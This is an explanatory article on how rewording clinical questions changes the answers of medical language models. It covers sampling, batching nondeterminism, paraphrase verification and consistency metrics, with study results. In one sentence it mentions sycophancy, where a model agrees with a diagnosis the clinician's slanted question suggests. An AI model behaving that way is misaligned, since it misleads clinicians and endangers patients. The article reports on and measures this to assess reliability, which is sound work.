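# Reworded questions and varying summaries: how reliable medical language models are, and what this means for patient safety

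## How medical language models are used and why wording affects their output

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a whole word or part of one. Developers train the program on very large collections of websites, articles and books, from which it learns statistical patterns of language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are familiar examples. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, the question and any attached records.

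People use LLMs in medicine to answer clinical questions, advise patients and summarise records. A doctor may ask which antibiotic suits someone with a penicillin allergy, and a patient may ask whether chest pain can wait until morning. Hospital software may use an LLM to condense years of notes into a paragraph before an appointment.

Such use is now common. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of 1,342 US physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) Of the physicians, 39% used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 28% used it to summarise patients' charts, up from 12%. These figures are self-reported, and the survey's definition of AI is somewhat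 broader than LLMs. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% used them to find out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day, but this is the company's own figure and includes questions about insurance and bills.

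### From prompt to answer

An LLM does not look up an answer and then put it into words. It works through a loop:

1. The software cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each one into numbers.
2. The model processes these numbers and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how well it would continue the text.
3. A formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.
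4. The software picks one token and appends it to the text.
5. The model processes the lengthened text and the loop starts again, until the answer is complete.

Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* that language models choose each token by statistical likelihood rather than factual correctness. The wording of a question can affect the output from the first token, because the model computes its probabilities from the sequence of tokens it receives, and two questions with the same clinical meaning but different words are different sequences. Training may bring the two sets of probabilities close together, but nothing in the procedure forces them to be equal.

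Rewording a question can change a model's recommendation when two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose a doctor asks whether to start a patient with newly diagnosed high blood pressure on amlodipine or lisinopril, two standard drugs. Suppose also that the answer depends on a single token, the drug's name, and that the model gives amlodipine a probability of 52% and lisinopril 48%. The doctor then rewords the question without changing any facts about the patient, and the probabilities become 47% and 53%. If the software always picks the more likely token, the recommendation changes from amlodipine to lisinopril.

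This reversal came from a small shift in scores, only 0.2, which took amlodipine from 0.08 ahead before the rewording to 0.12 behind after it. If amlodipine had started at a probability of 90%, the same shift would have lowered it to 88%, and nobody would have seen a change. The effect of a rewording therefore depends on how close the competing answers were beforehand and how much the rewording shifts their scores.

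Experiments outside medicine support this. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports how small edits to the input affected six models' answers to French questions. Among the questions each model had first answered correctly, its answers most often became wrong in the quarter with the smallest margins between its two most probable answers. This was true of all six models. A near-tie in a model's scores therefore does not show that both options are medically acceptable, because one of them may be wrong.

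Each chosen token then becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one. If the model has chosen "amlodipine", the text that follows is likely to mention ankle swelling, whereas "lisinopril" is likely to be followed by kidney function and potassium. In both cases the reader gets a fluent recommendation with reasons that fit the drug, and may not be able to tell from the text that the two drugs were almost equally likely to be chosen.

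An experiment on school mathematics problems suggests how much a small change in a model's input can affect its output. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), the researchers blocked a small model's access to one prompt word that their method had classed as inert, then compared the new responses with the originals. The two texts first differed at a number, a logical term or the name of something in 45.3% of cases, and at an ordinary word in the rest. The reasoning changed in substance in 29.4% of responses and the final answer in 23.0%. More answers went from wrong to right (13.5%) than from right to wrong (4.6%), so a changed answer was not necessarily a worse one. Blocking a word throughout an answer is a harsher intervention than paraphrasing, and these figures should not be taken as rates for reworded medical questions.

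### Why the identical prompt can give different text

The example assumed that the software always takes the most probable token. Engineers call this greedy decoding. Many systems instead draw the token at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of that token is

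$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them. At $T=0.5$, amlodipine's 52% becomes 54%, while a leading probability of 90% becomes almost 99%. Temperature zero means greedy decoding.

The effect of rewording a question depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero, the doctor's first wording always yields amlodipine and the second always yields lisinopril. At $T=1$, the first wording yields amlodipine in about 52 of 100 runs and the second in about 47. If each wording is run once at this temperature and the answers differ, the rewording may not be the cause, because the same question asked twice would also give different answers about half the time. Measuring the effect of wording requires separating it from this run-to-run variation.

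Output often still varies at temperature zero, the setting that should remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. The company's engineers sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

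Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,230 plus 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token.

Rounding by itself would produce the same slightly inexact result each time. The results vary because a server saves time by processing requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. The software picks an order of addition that is fast for that batch, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, although no information passes between users. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and *LLM-42* (2026) give the same explanation. When the engineers at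 Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slowed the system down. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a run that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of the two fixed versions.

Batching can also change a model's output when the two leading scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small open model on the same text twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed at all 32,640 steps. In the batch, the top-ranked token changed at 62 steps, and at all 62 the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Only 4.3% of steps were that close. With a coarser number format, the disturbances grew eightfold, and the largest would easily have reversed the lead of 0.08 in the blood-pressure example.

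Even a rate of 62 in 32,640 can matter, because an answer contains hundreds of tokens and one early change can redirect the rest. On school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of generated answers differed somewhere between solo and batched runs, before they applied any remedy. Many such differences are harmless, like the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. Bassan and colleagues say the same of variation in general, but add that a single word chosen midway can shift the meaning of the rest of the text. They also note that a provider can release a new version of a model without the user noticing, after which the same prompt may give different output.

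### Established causes and conjecture

It is well established that the probabilities depend on the exact text and that sampling adds chance, because both follow from how the programs work. The batch explanation rests on an experiment in which removing the suspected cause removed the effect. The effect can also be avoided through engineering, since Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens with a more precise number format.

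Much less is known about why a particular paraphrase changes the probabilities by a given amount or in a given direction. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) treated the model as a mathematical function of its input and estimated how much its output can change when the prompt is replaced with a similar wording. The upper limit they derived on this change for two prompts with the same meaning was too high to guarantee similar probabilities. This explains why large shifts are possible but does not predict when one will occur.

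One conjecture is that models answer questions most accurately when the phrasing resembles their training text. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) offers evidence from school science questions, where rewording changed 102 of a small model's answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. The researchers concluded that some of the original correct answers had depended on lucky phrasing. The results fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

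Another conjecture is that wording affects output because representations of different tasks compete inside the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that illustrate it by examples. Both styles engaged some of the same internal components, but to different degrees, and at least some failures occurred when representations of other tasks diluted the signal of the intended one. Instructions and examples differ much more than two versions of a patient's question do, so this is at best a partial explanation of why rewording a question changes the answer.

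Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that slight changes to a prompt could severely disturb how a model combined parts of its input, even when the output stayed the same. Larger models and those with further supervised training were less sensitive. This calls for caution about the mechanistic studies in general, because several used models far smaller than the ones in current medical products, and none set out to study medical questions. The mechanism should carry over to those products, but the rates found in these studies may well not.

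### Where wording enters

Wording matters most obviously when patients describe their own symptoms. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a report from the US broadcaster NPR, tells of two people in an Oxford study who described the same invented, life-threatening emergency to a chatbot. The chatbot told one, who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", to go to hospital at once. It told the other, who did not use that phrase, to take aspirin and stay at home. The descriptions differed in clinical content as well as wording, because the severity of a headache is a clinical fact. A doctor would have asked about it, but patients do not know which of their words are clinically important.

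The questions clinicians type can be terse or detailed, and neutral or slanted towards a diagnosis they already have in mind. A slanted question may trigger sycophancy, the tendency of these models to agree with what the user seems to believe.

Medical software usually wraps the user's request in a template of standing instructions that the user didn't write. Liu and Chu found that templates typically affected the model's scores more than the questions inside them did. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, describe a summarising tool in the record system of UC San Diego Health, which sent every request to the model with the same fixed prompt at all practice sites. They suspect the fixed prompt contributed to the omissions physicians reported, since emergency doctors and family doctors look for different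 things in a chart. Editing a template like this one can have a wider effect than a patient's phrasing in one conversation, because it can alter every patient's summaries at once.

The source notes are also part of the prompt. In the San Diego tool, the physician selected which notes to summarise, and their text, perhaps written years earlier, went to the model along with the template. The length of the notes also mattered, because the tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. As a result, one physician complained of a summary that covered just two notes. Newer models accept far more text, so the prompt can include more of other people's wording.

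## What counts as the same question, and how consistency is measured

To measure consistency, researchers have to decide which prompts count as the same question and which replies count as the same answer. Researchers make these decisions differently across published studies, so two figures for "prompt sensitivity" may measure different things.

### Paraphrase and other changes of wording

A paraphrase is a rewording that leaves the question and every clinical fact unchanged, including details that a single word or digit can alter, such as a dose, the side of the body, the time since symptoms began, and whether a finding is present or absent. A rewording can be tested by checking that everything in each version follows from the other, which logicians call entailment in both directions.

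Suppose someone asks, "A 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes has had chest pain for two hours. Should he go to hospital now?" This question can be reworded in several ways.

| Change | Example | Effect on the facts and the question |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Should a 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes go to hospital now? He has had pain in his chest for two hours." | None |
| Framing | "He doesn't need to go to hospital now, does he?" in place of the last sentence | The facts stay the same, but the question now suggests an answer |
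| Register | "58M, T2DM, CP × 2 h. Hospital now?" | None, for a reader who knows the abbreviations |
| Typing errors | "58 yr old man wiht type 2 diabetis, chest pian 2 hours, shoud he go to hospital now" | None, if the reader can recover the intended words |
| Added fact | "He is also sweating." | The case is different and more worrying |
| Missing fact | The diabetes drops out | The case is different, and the reader may judge the risk to be lower |

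These categories overlap. A change of register is also a paraphrase if it preserves every fact, but technical terms often include details that plain words lack. Misspelling "diabetes" as "diabetis" is harmless, but typing "50 mg" for "5 mg" changes a fact. A change of framing always fails the test because it changes the question. "Is this drug safe?" and "Is this drug dangerous?" should lead to the same account of the evidence, but a "yes" to one means "no" to the other.

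Studies differ in what they count as the same question. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) accepts translation between clinical and lay language as a paraphrase if it passes the study's checks. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) also treats as equivalent a prompt that tells the model to respond as a practising physician, although this adds an instruction. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes positively and negatively framed questions as semantically equivalent, which the strict definition rules out. None of these choices is a mistake, but they mean that rates from different studies are not interchangeable.

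### Hard cases

"The patient has chest pain" and "the patient denies chest pain" differ by one word and state opposite facts. In medical notes, "denies" means that the patient reports not having the symptom, which is a slightly weaker claim than "has no chest pain".

Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" doesn't change the meaning of a question when a clinician writes both versions, as in an exam. The terms may not be equivalent in a patient's chat message, because some people say "heart attack" when they mean a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping.

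Replacing "uterine carcinosarcoma" with "womb cancer" changes the question, because carcinosarcoma is a rare, aggressive type of womb cancer and most womb cancers are of other types. A model that gives different treatment advice for the two terms may therefore be answering both questions correctly. A faithful plain version would specify the type, for example "a rare, aggressive womb cancer called carcinosarcoma".

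Brand and generic drug names, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, are usually interchangeable in a question. But some brand names also specify how the drug is released in the body. Prograf and Advagraf both contain tacrolimus, which helps prevent rejection of a transplanted organ. Patients take Prograf twice a day and Advagraf once. Replacing "Advagraf" with "tacrolimus" removes the information about release, and the reverse adds it. This hardly matters when the question is what the drug is for, but it is very important if the patient has missed a dose.

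### Whether wording is itself evidence about the patient

A serious objection to paraphrase tests is that wording can carry information about the patient. Doctors learn from how people speak as well as from what they report. Jumbled writing from someone who takes insulin, for example, could be a sign of low blood sugar, which causes confusion. A model that gives the same answer regardless of wording would miss such signs, so a changed answer may be right.

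Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. With $D$ for the disease and $w$ for the wording,

$$\frac{P(D \mid w)}{P(\text{not } D \mid w)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(w \mid D)}{P(w \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose the reported symptoms alone give the insulin user a 10% chance of low blood sugar, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that jumbled writing is three times as common among people with low blood sugar as among those without it. Jumbled writing would then raise the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance, which could well justify more urgent advice.

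In the same formula, wording is evidence only when the last ratio differs from 1, and for many rewordings there is no reason to think it does. For example, there is no known evidence that patients with a clot in the lung use the passive voice more often than other patients. If a model's diagnosis changes when "the doctor examined him" becomes "he was examined by the doctor", at least one of the two answers is not the best available, unless the options were equally good. In an exam question, the examiner chooses the wording, so it gives no information about the invented patient.

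Wording can also call for a different style of answer even when the recommended care should be the same. Someone who writes "womb cancer" may need a plainer explanation and an extra question about the exact diagnosis, but the appropriate treatment for the disease doesn't change.

Treating style as evidence is also dangerous. If people who write in a certain way have received less care, a model trained on the resulting text could learn to recommend less care for them. The association would be real, but it would reflect how people were treated rather than what they needed.

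The objection is still partly valid for messages that patients write themselves, but it is weak for rewordings that alter only grammar, order or abbreviations. When studying patients' own messages, researchers need to count changed answers and also assess whether the new advice is better or worse.

### Why similarity scores miss negation and severity

Checking thousands of rewordings by hand is slow, so many researchers have used automatic similarity scores. The simplest kind compares words, and it can rate a contradiction as more similar than a near-paraphrase. "The patient has chest pain" and "the patient denies chest pain" share four of the six different words they contain between them, a score of 0.67. "He reports pain in his chest" means nearly the same as the first sentence but shares only two of nine words with it, a score of 0.22.

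More advanced scores use embeddings. A program converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Embeddings place "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" close together, even though they share no words. But training also tends to place words near each other when they occur in similar surroundings, as opposites do. "Has" and "denies" both precede a symptom, "mild" and "severe" precede "pain", and "left" and "right" precede "arm". Cosine similarity then reduces the comparison of two sentences to one number, in which a shared topic counts for a lot and a reversed fact may count for very little. Alkaeed and colleagues reject similarity scores for this reason. Raising the cut-off does not solve the problem,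 because one strict enough to exclude a change from "has" to "denies" may also exclude good lay rewordings.

Cosine similarity can also miss disagreement between answers, because two texts can share a topic, vocabulary and citations but reach different conclusions. Yun and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity of two answers was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower when the questions had opposite framings than when the same question was asked twice. Yet in all eight models, answers to oppositely framed questions agreed less often on what the clinical evidence showed.

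### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

Alkaeed and colleagues replaced similarity with entailment. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and 100 from DiagnosisQA, a set of diagnostic questions.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote ten rewordings of each question, which made 2,000 candidates. The answer options and their order stayed the same.
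3. Three natural language inference (NLI) models tested whether each rewording and its original entailed each other. This left 1,776.
4. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and the medical model MedLLaMA3, answered yes or no to whether the clinical meaning was exactly the same. They accepted 1,753 and rejected 23.
5. One licensed clinician reviewed the same 1,776 without seeing the judges' verdicts, then looked again at the 23 rejects and reinstated eight. The final set contains 1,761 rewordings, an average of 8.8 per question.

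GPT-4o-mini wrote each of the ten rewordings in step 2 by making a set type of change. Some expanded or introduced abbreviations, replaced clinical terms with lay ones or the reverse, reordered the syntax, or turned active sentences into passive ones. Others asked the question in a different way without suggesting an answer, imitated the style of medical notes, changed the layout, or cut redundant words. The instructions prohibited changes to numbers, units, negation, timing, side of the body, severity, drugs or doses. If a rewording was too close to the original or to another rewording, the software prompted GPT-4o-mini for a new one, up to three times.

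The NLI models in step 3 are much smaller programs than a chatbot. Given two texts, an NLI model outputs three probabilities, which add up to 1: that the first text entails the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. For an original $p$ and a rewording $p'$, the pair passes if

$$e(p \to p') \ge 0.85 \quad\text{and}\quad e(p' \to p) \ge 0.85$$

where $e$ is the probability of entailment, and if the probability of contradiction stays below a separate limit in both directions. At least two of the three NLI models must pass the pair. Testing both directions is what should catch "womb cancer". An NLI model should find that "uterine carcinosarcoma" entails it, and then find that the reverse does not hold.

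This is a considerable improvement on similarity scores, and the clinician accepted 99.2% of the rewordings that passed the NLI models. But only one of the three NLI models had medical training, so the two general-purpose models could approve a rewording without its agreement. The researchers also chose the 0.85 cut-off based on what the LLM judges accepted, so the judges were not a fully independent check on the filter.

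Alkaeed and colleagues also relied on a single clinician to judge whether two sentences match, which is a weak basis for a standard. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems that audit hospital records, two clinicians independently reviewed 25 cases and gave the same verdict on 80%. Agreement would probably be higher for matching sentences, which is easier than auditing a record, but Alkaeed and colleagues can't measure it without a second clinician's judgments.

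The clinician reviewed only the candidates that passed the NLI filter, so some of the 224 that the filter removed may have been good rewordings. If the filter tended to drop looser rewordings, such as free translations into lay language, the final set is easier than the rewordings people produce in practice, and tests based on it would understate the effect of wording.

### Three measures of stability

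With a verified set of paraphrases, one can count how often the answer changes. For multiple-choice questions, two answers are the same if they select the same option. Let $V(p)$ be the set of verified paraphrases of question $p$, and $M(p)$ the model's answer. Alkaeed and colleagues define Meaning-Preserving Variation Sensitivity (MVS) as the share of paraphrases whose answer differs from the answer to the original:

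$$\mathrm{MVS}(p) = \frac{1}{|V(p)|}\sum_{p' \in V(p)} \mathbf{1}\left[M(p) \ne M(p')\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. An MVS of 0 means no paraphrase changed the answer.

Confidence variation is the average change in the model's confidence $C$, which is the probability it gives to whichever option it selects:

$$\Delta C(p) = \frac{1}{|V(p)|}\sum_{p' \in V(p)} \left|C(p) - C(p')\right|$$

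This measure can be small even when the answer reverses. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the recommendation changed from one drug to the other, but the confidence rose only from 0.52 to 0.53.

Neither formula takes account of whether the answer is correct. For this, let $s$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The instability of a question is the difference between the best and worst $s$ among the original and all its paraphrases:

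$$I(p) = \max_{q \in \{p\} \cup V(p)} s(q) \;-\; \min_{q \in \{p\} \cup V(p)} s(q)$$

Worst-Case Instability (WCI) is the share of questions that a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong counts as stable.

Two invented questions show how the measures can diverge. Each has ten paraphrases, and the correct option is B in both.

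| | Answer to the original | Answers to the ten paraphrases | MVS | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | B (correct) | B eight times, C once, D once | 0.2 | 1 |
| Question 2 | C (wrong) | C seven times, A once, D twice | 0.3 | 0 |

The answers to Question 2 change more often, but every one of them is wrong, so its instability is zero. WCI doesn't register these changes, though they can matter a great deal, for example if C is an unnecessary blood test and D is a drug to which the patient is allergic. Conversely, a question the model answers incorrectly in its original form and correctly in one paraphrase has an instability of 1, even though the rewording improved the answer.

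WCI also depends on how many paraphrases the researchers try. Suppose each paraphrase has a 5% chance of changing whether the answer is correct, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 23% with five paraphrases, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Real paraphrases of one question are not independent, so the chance rises more slowly in practice, but WCI figures are still comparable only between tests with similar numbers of paraphrases. Alkaeed and colleagues used ten, following *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of general requests that found ten enough to reflect the variability in performance.

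Hariprasad instead measures majority agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one. If five wordings produce A, B, B, B and A, majority agreement is 3/5, or 0.60. If the first answer belongs to the original question, the MVS is 0.75, because three of the four rewordings get a different answer. If the original had received one of the B answers, the MVS would be 0.50. Majority agreement doesn't depend on which wording is the original, but it also doesn't show how often a user who departs from the standard phrasing would get a different answer.

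A model can score high on any of these consistency measures and still have low accuracy. In Hariprasad's tests, Gemma 2, a small Google model, gave the same wrong answer to all five versions of 77 out of 200 MedQA questions. Hariprasad calls this "reliable incorrectness". It is arguably harder to detect than inconsistency, because rewording the question produces the same mistake.

### Separating the effect of wording from chance

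The formulas for MVS and WCI assume that the model gives one fixed answer to each wording. Chatbots usually sample their output, so the same wording can produce different answers. A study that tests each wording only once will therefore count some random variation as an effect of wording.

Measuring the effect of rewording requires a baseline for how often the answer changes when the question stays the same. Yun and colleagues sampled two answers to the same positively framed question and found that their conclusions agreed in 76.2% of pairs on average. When one question was framed positively and the other negatively, agreement was 72.0%. The difference in framing therefore raised disagreement from 23.8% to 28.0%, an increase of 4.2 percentage points. Without the baseline, all of the 28.0% would appear to result from framing.

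Subtraction is necessary, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the first of them with probability $a$ under one wording and $b$ under another. Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$ or $2b(1-b)$, depending on which wording it is. Two answers to different wordings disagree with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$. Subtracting the average of the two baselines leaves

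$$a(1-b)+b(1-a) - \left[a(1-a)+b(1-b)\right] = (a-b)^2$$

The excess disagreement is the square of the shift in probability, so a small shift produces a much smaller excess. In the blood-pressure example, the probability of amlodipine fell by 5 percentage points, but the excess disagreement is only a quarter of a point. A shift of 20 points would produce an excess of 4. The study by Yun and colleagues had four possible conclusions and thousands of different questions, so its 4.2 points don't convert directly into a shift in probability. But that figure doesn't imply that framing moved the probabilities by only about 4 points.

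A more informative method is to run every wording many times and compare how often each answer appears, but this takes a lot of computing. Detecting a fall in an answer's frequency from 52% to 47% takes about 1,570 runs of each wording, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power). Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes about 95.

Researchers can avoid sampling noise by removing the randomness from how a model's answer is chosen. Hariprasad set the temperature to zero. Alkaeed and colleagues generated no text. They gave each model the question and options followed by the cue "Answer:", and took whichever of the five tokens A to E had the highest probability. A changed answer must then come from the changed wording, apart from the small rounding effects that batching can cause. This measures the model's most probable answer under controlled conditions, but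 users of a chatbot that samples its output will see the combined effects of wording and chance.

### The worst of several answers

Average scores conceal run-to-run variation in another way. A model that answers every question correctly 90% of the time has the same average as one that answers half the questions correctly every time and the other half 80% of the time. Worst-of-k scoring distinguishes them. The evaluator draws $k$ answers to the identical prompt and keeps only the worst. If answers are simply right or wrong, and $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a question were right, the expected score is

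$$W_k = \left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^k$$

when the same answer may be drawn more than once. At $k=10$, the model that is right 90% of the time on everything scores 0.35, and the other scores 0.55. A patient asks only once and won't receive the worst of ten answers every time. But a service that handles the same question from many patients will give the bad answer to some of them.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, brought this kind of score to medical evaluation. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance fell by one third. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same metric to six models, each of which answered 60 clinical cases ten times. When $k$ reached ten, the score of the best model, MedGPT, had fallen by about a third,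 and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B had fallen by two thirds.

The general pattern of decline is more trustworthy than the ranking. Medlinker, the company behind MedGPT, employs several of the researchers, including the first author. DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models tested, was also the automatic grader. All six date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may be steadier.

Later tests don't always report the worst case. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench with 525 cases based on clinicians' queries. It reports a single score for this test, adjusted for response length. For another test, which involves work in electronic health records, it runs each case three times and averages the results. A case that the system passes twice and fails once contributes 0.67, so the average doesn't show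 whether failures were scattered across many cases or concentrated in a few. For repeated attempts, Chatrath and colleagues include separate figures for average accuracy, success on every attempt, and agreement between verdicts. These figures help distinguish a system that gives the same wrong verdict on a case each time from one whose verdicts vary.

Worst-of-k scoring and WCI measure different things. *CARM* (2026), a study of how to train models on mathematics, describes worst-of-k as a strict measure of repeatability and warns against reading it as robustness to altered inputs. A model may give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt and still change its answer whenever the wording changes. Alkaeed and colleagues' method produces one fixed answer per wording, so a model's worst-of-k score would be the same at every value of $k$.

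### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from the way researchers score answers. They gave seven models questions from six non-medical tests, each with 12 templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested form of the reply. They graded the answers once with conventional rigid methods and once with an LLM judge, which checked only whether each answer matched the correct one.

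On one set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was about half a percentage point. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

Rigid scoring can make a model seem more sensitive to rewording than it is. One method reads only the probabilities of the option labels. If a template asks the model to begin with "I have chosen option", the model may put almost all its probability on "I", and the small remainder spread over the labels is a poor guide to the answer it would have given. Another method counts matching words, so "fifty years" receives half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". On a set of mathematics problems, where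 the rigid scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, it measured about as little sensitivity as the LLM judge did. This supports the explanation that rigid scorers overstate sensitivity when they fail to recognise equivalent answers.

The argument is convincing for average accuracy and model rankings, but it applies much less to individual questions. If a new template turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy and its standard deviation across templates stay the same. Most of the changes in the school science experiment described earlier cancelled out in this way.

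In Hua and colleagues' study, students graded the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates, with one model per test. Correctness was identical across the templates for 73% of questions. The researchers cite this as support for their conclusion, but correctness varied for the other 27%, which is in effect a WCI measured without a rigid scorer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, correctness varied for 48%. Neither rate counts changes from one wrong answer to another. A hospital needs this kind of figure, rather than the standard deviation of accuracy, to know whether a given patient's advice depends on the phrasing.

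The experiment varied the instructions around the question, not the question itself, so it can't show how models respond when a doctor describes the same patient in different words.

Some medical studies use the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. Alkaeed and colleagues, for example, read option probabilities. The effect on their results is probably limited, because the template, the options and the cue "Answer:" stay the same while only the question is reworded. A poor fit between template and model would affect the original and its paraphrases alike. It could still make the leading option less certain, so that rewording changes the answer more easily. The option with the highest probability also may not be the one the model would choose after writing out its reasoning, so the rates may not hold for ordinary chatbot use.

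Hariprasad's scoring is more vulnerable to misread answers, because the template itself varies. The software cut each reply off after ten tokens and took the first standalone letter from A to D as the answer, so a reply that began "A patient with these symptoms" could count as option A. Replies with no recognisable answer were labelled UNKNOWN, which counted as an answer in the consistency score. These rules can exaggerate a model's stability as well as its sensitivity. For Meditron-7B, a medical model not trained to follow instructions, 99% of replies to one set of research questions were labelled UNKNOWN. By Hariprasad's formula, its consistency on those questions must be at least 0.99, even though almost none of its replies had a recognisable answer.

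## Neutral rewording: what tests of medical questions have found

Most answers to medical questions stay the same when the question is neutrally reworded. The share that changes has ranged from about 2% to more than half, depending on the model and the task, and it can be large even when the model's accuracy does not change.

### Results with verified paraphrases

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) on their verified paraphrases. Seven were general-purpose models and nine had extra medical training. The models' average MVS ranged from 0.07 to 0.16 on DiagnosisQA and from 0.07 to 0.17 on MedQA, so between one in fourteen and one in six paraphrases changed the answer. WCI was 18–34% on DiagnosisQA and 15–37% on MedQA. The least stable models got more than a third of questions right or wrong depending on the wording.

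The changes were concentrated in certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, had an average MVS of 0.12 on MedQA, with a standard deviation of 0.24 between questions. With roughly nine paraphrases per question, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.11 if every question had been equally vulnerable. The model must therefore have given the same answer to many questions under nearly every wording, while often changing its answer to others. Near-ties between answer options would produce this pattern.

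A low WCI can also reflect poor accuracy. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest WCI on MedQA, 15%, but was one of the two least accurate models. It answered 29% of the original questions correctly, when guessing would have scored 20%, and it looked stable largely because it was wrong under every wording. The most accurate model on MedQA, a biomedical version of Qwen 3, answered 72% correctly and had the highest WCI, 37%.

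Asking the question in a different form was among the rewordings that changed the answers most on both datasets. An example would be replacing "What is the most likely diagnosis?" with "Which condition best explains these findings?" Translating clinical terms into lay language also changed many answers, particularly on MedQA. Expanding or introducing abbreviations and switching from the active to the passive voice had little effect.

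This ranking may partly reflect how much text each rewording altered. Expanding one abbreviation in a long case description changes little of the text, and the software accepted such small edits unless the new version was nearly identical to the original. A lay translation can replace a dozen terms and is also the type of rewording most likely to lose a little precision. A single clinician had to catch any loss that the automatic checks missed. The results therefore don't establish that models understand lay language less well.

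In a second test, which had looser checks, Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, gave five models 100 questions per condition from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original wording to about 96% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. The paper's conclusion calls this a fall in accuracy, although its methods define the measure as the share of valid responses.

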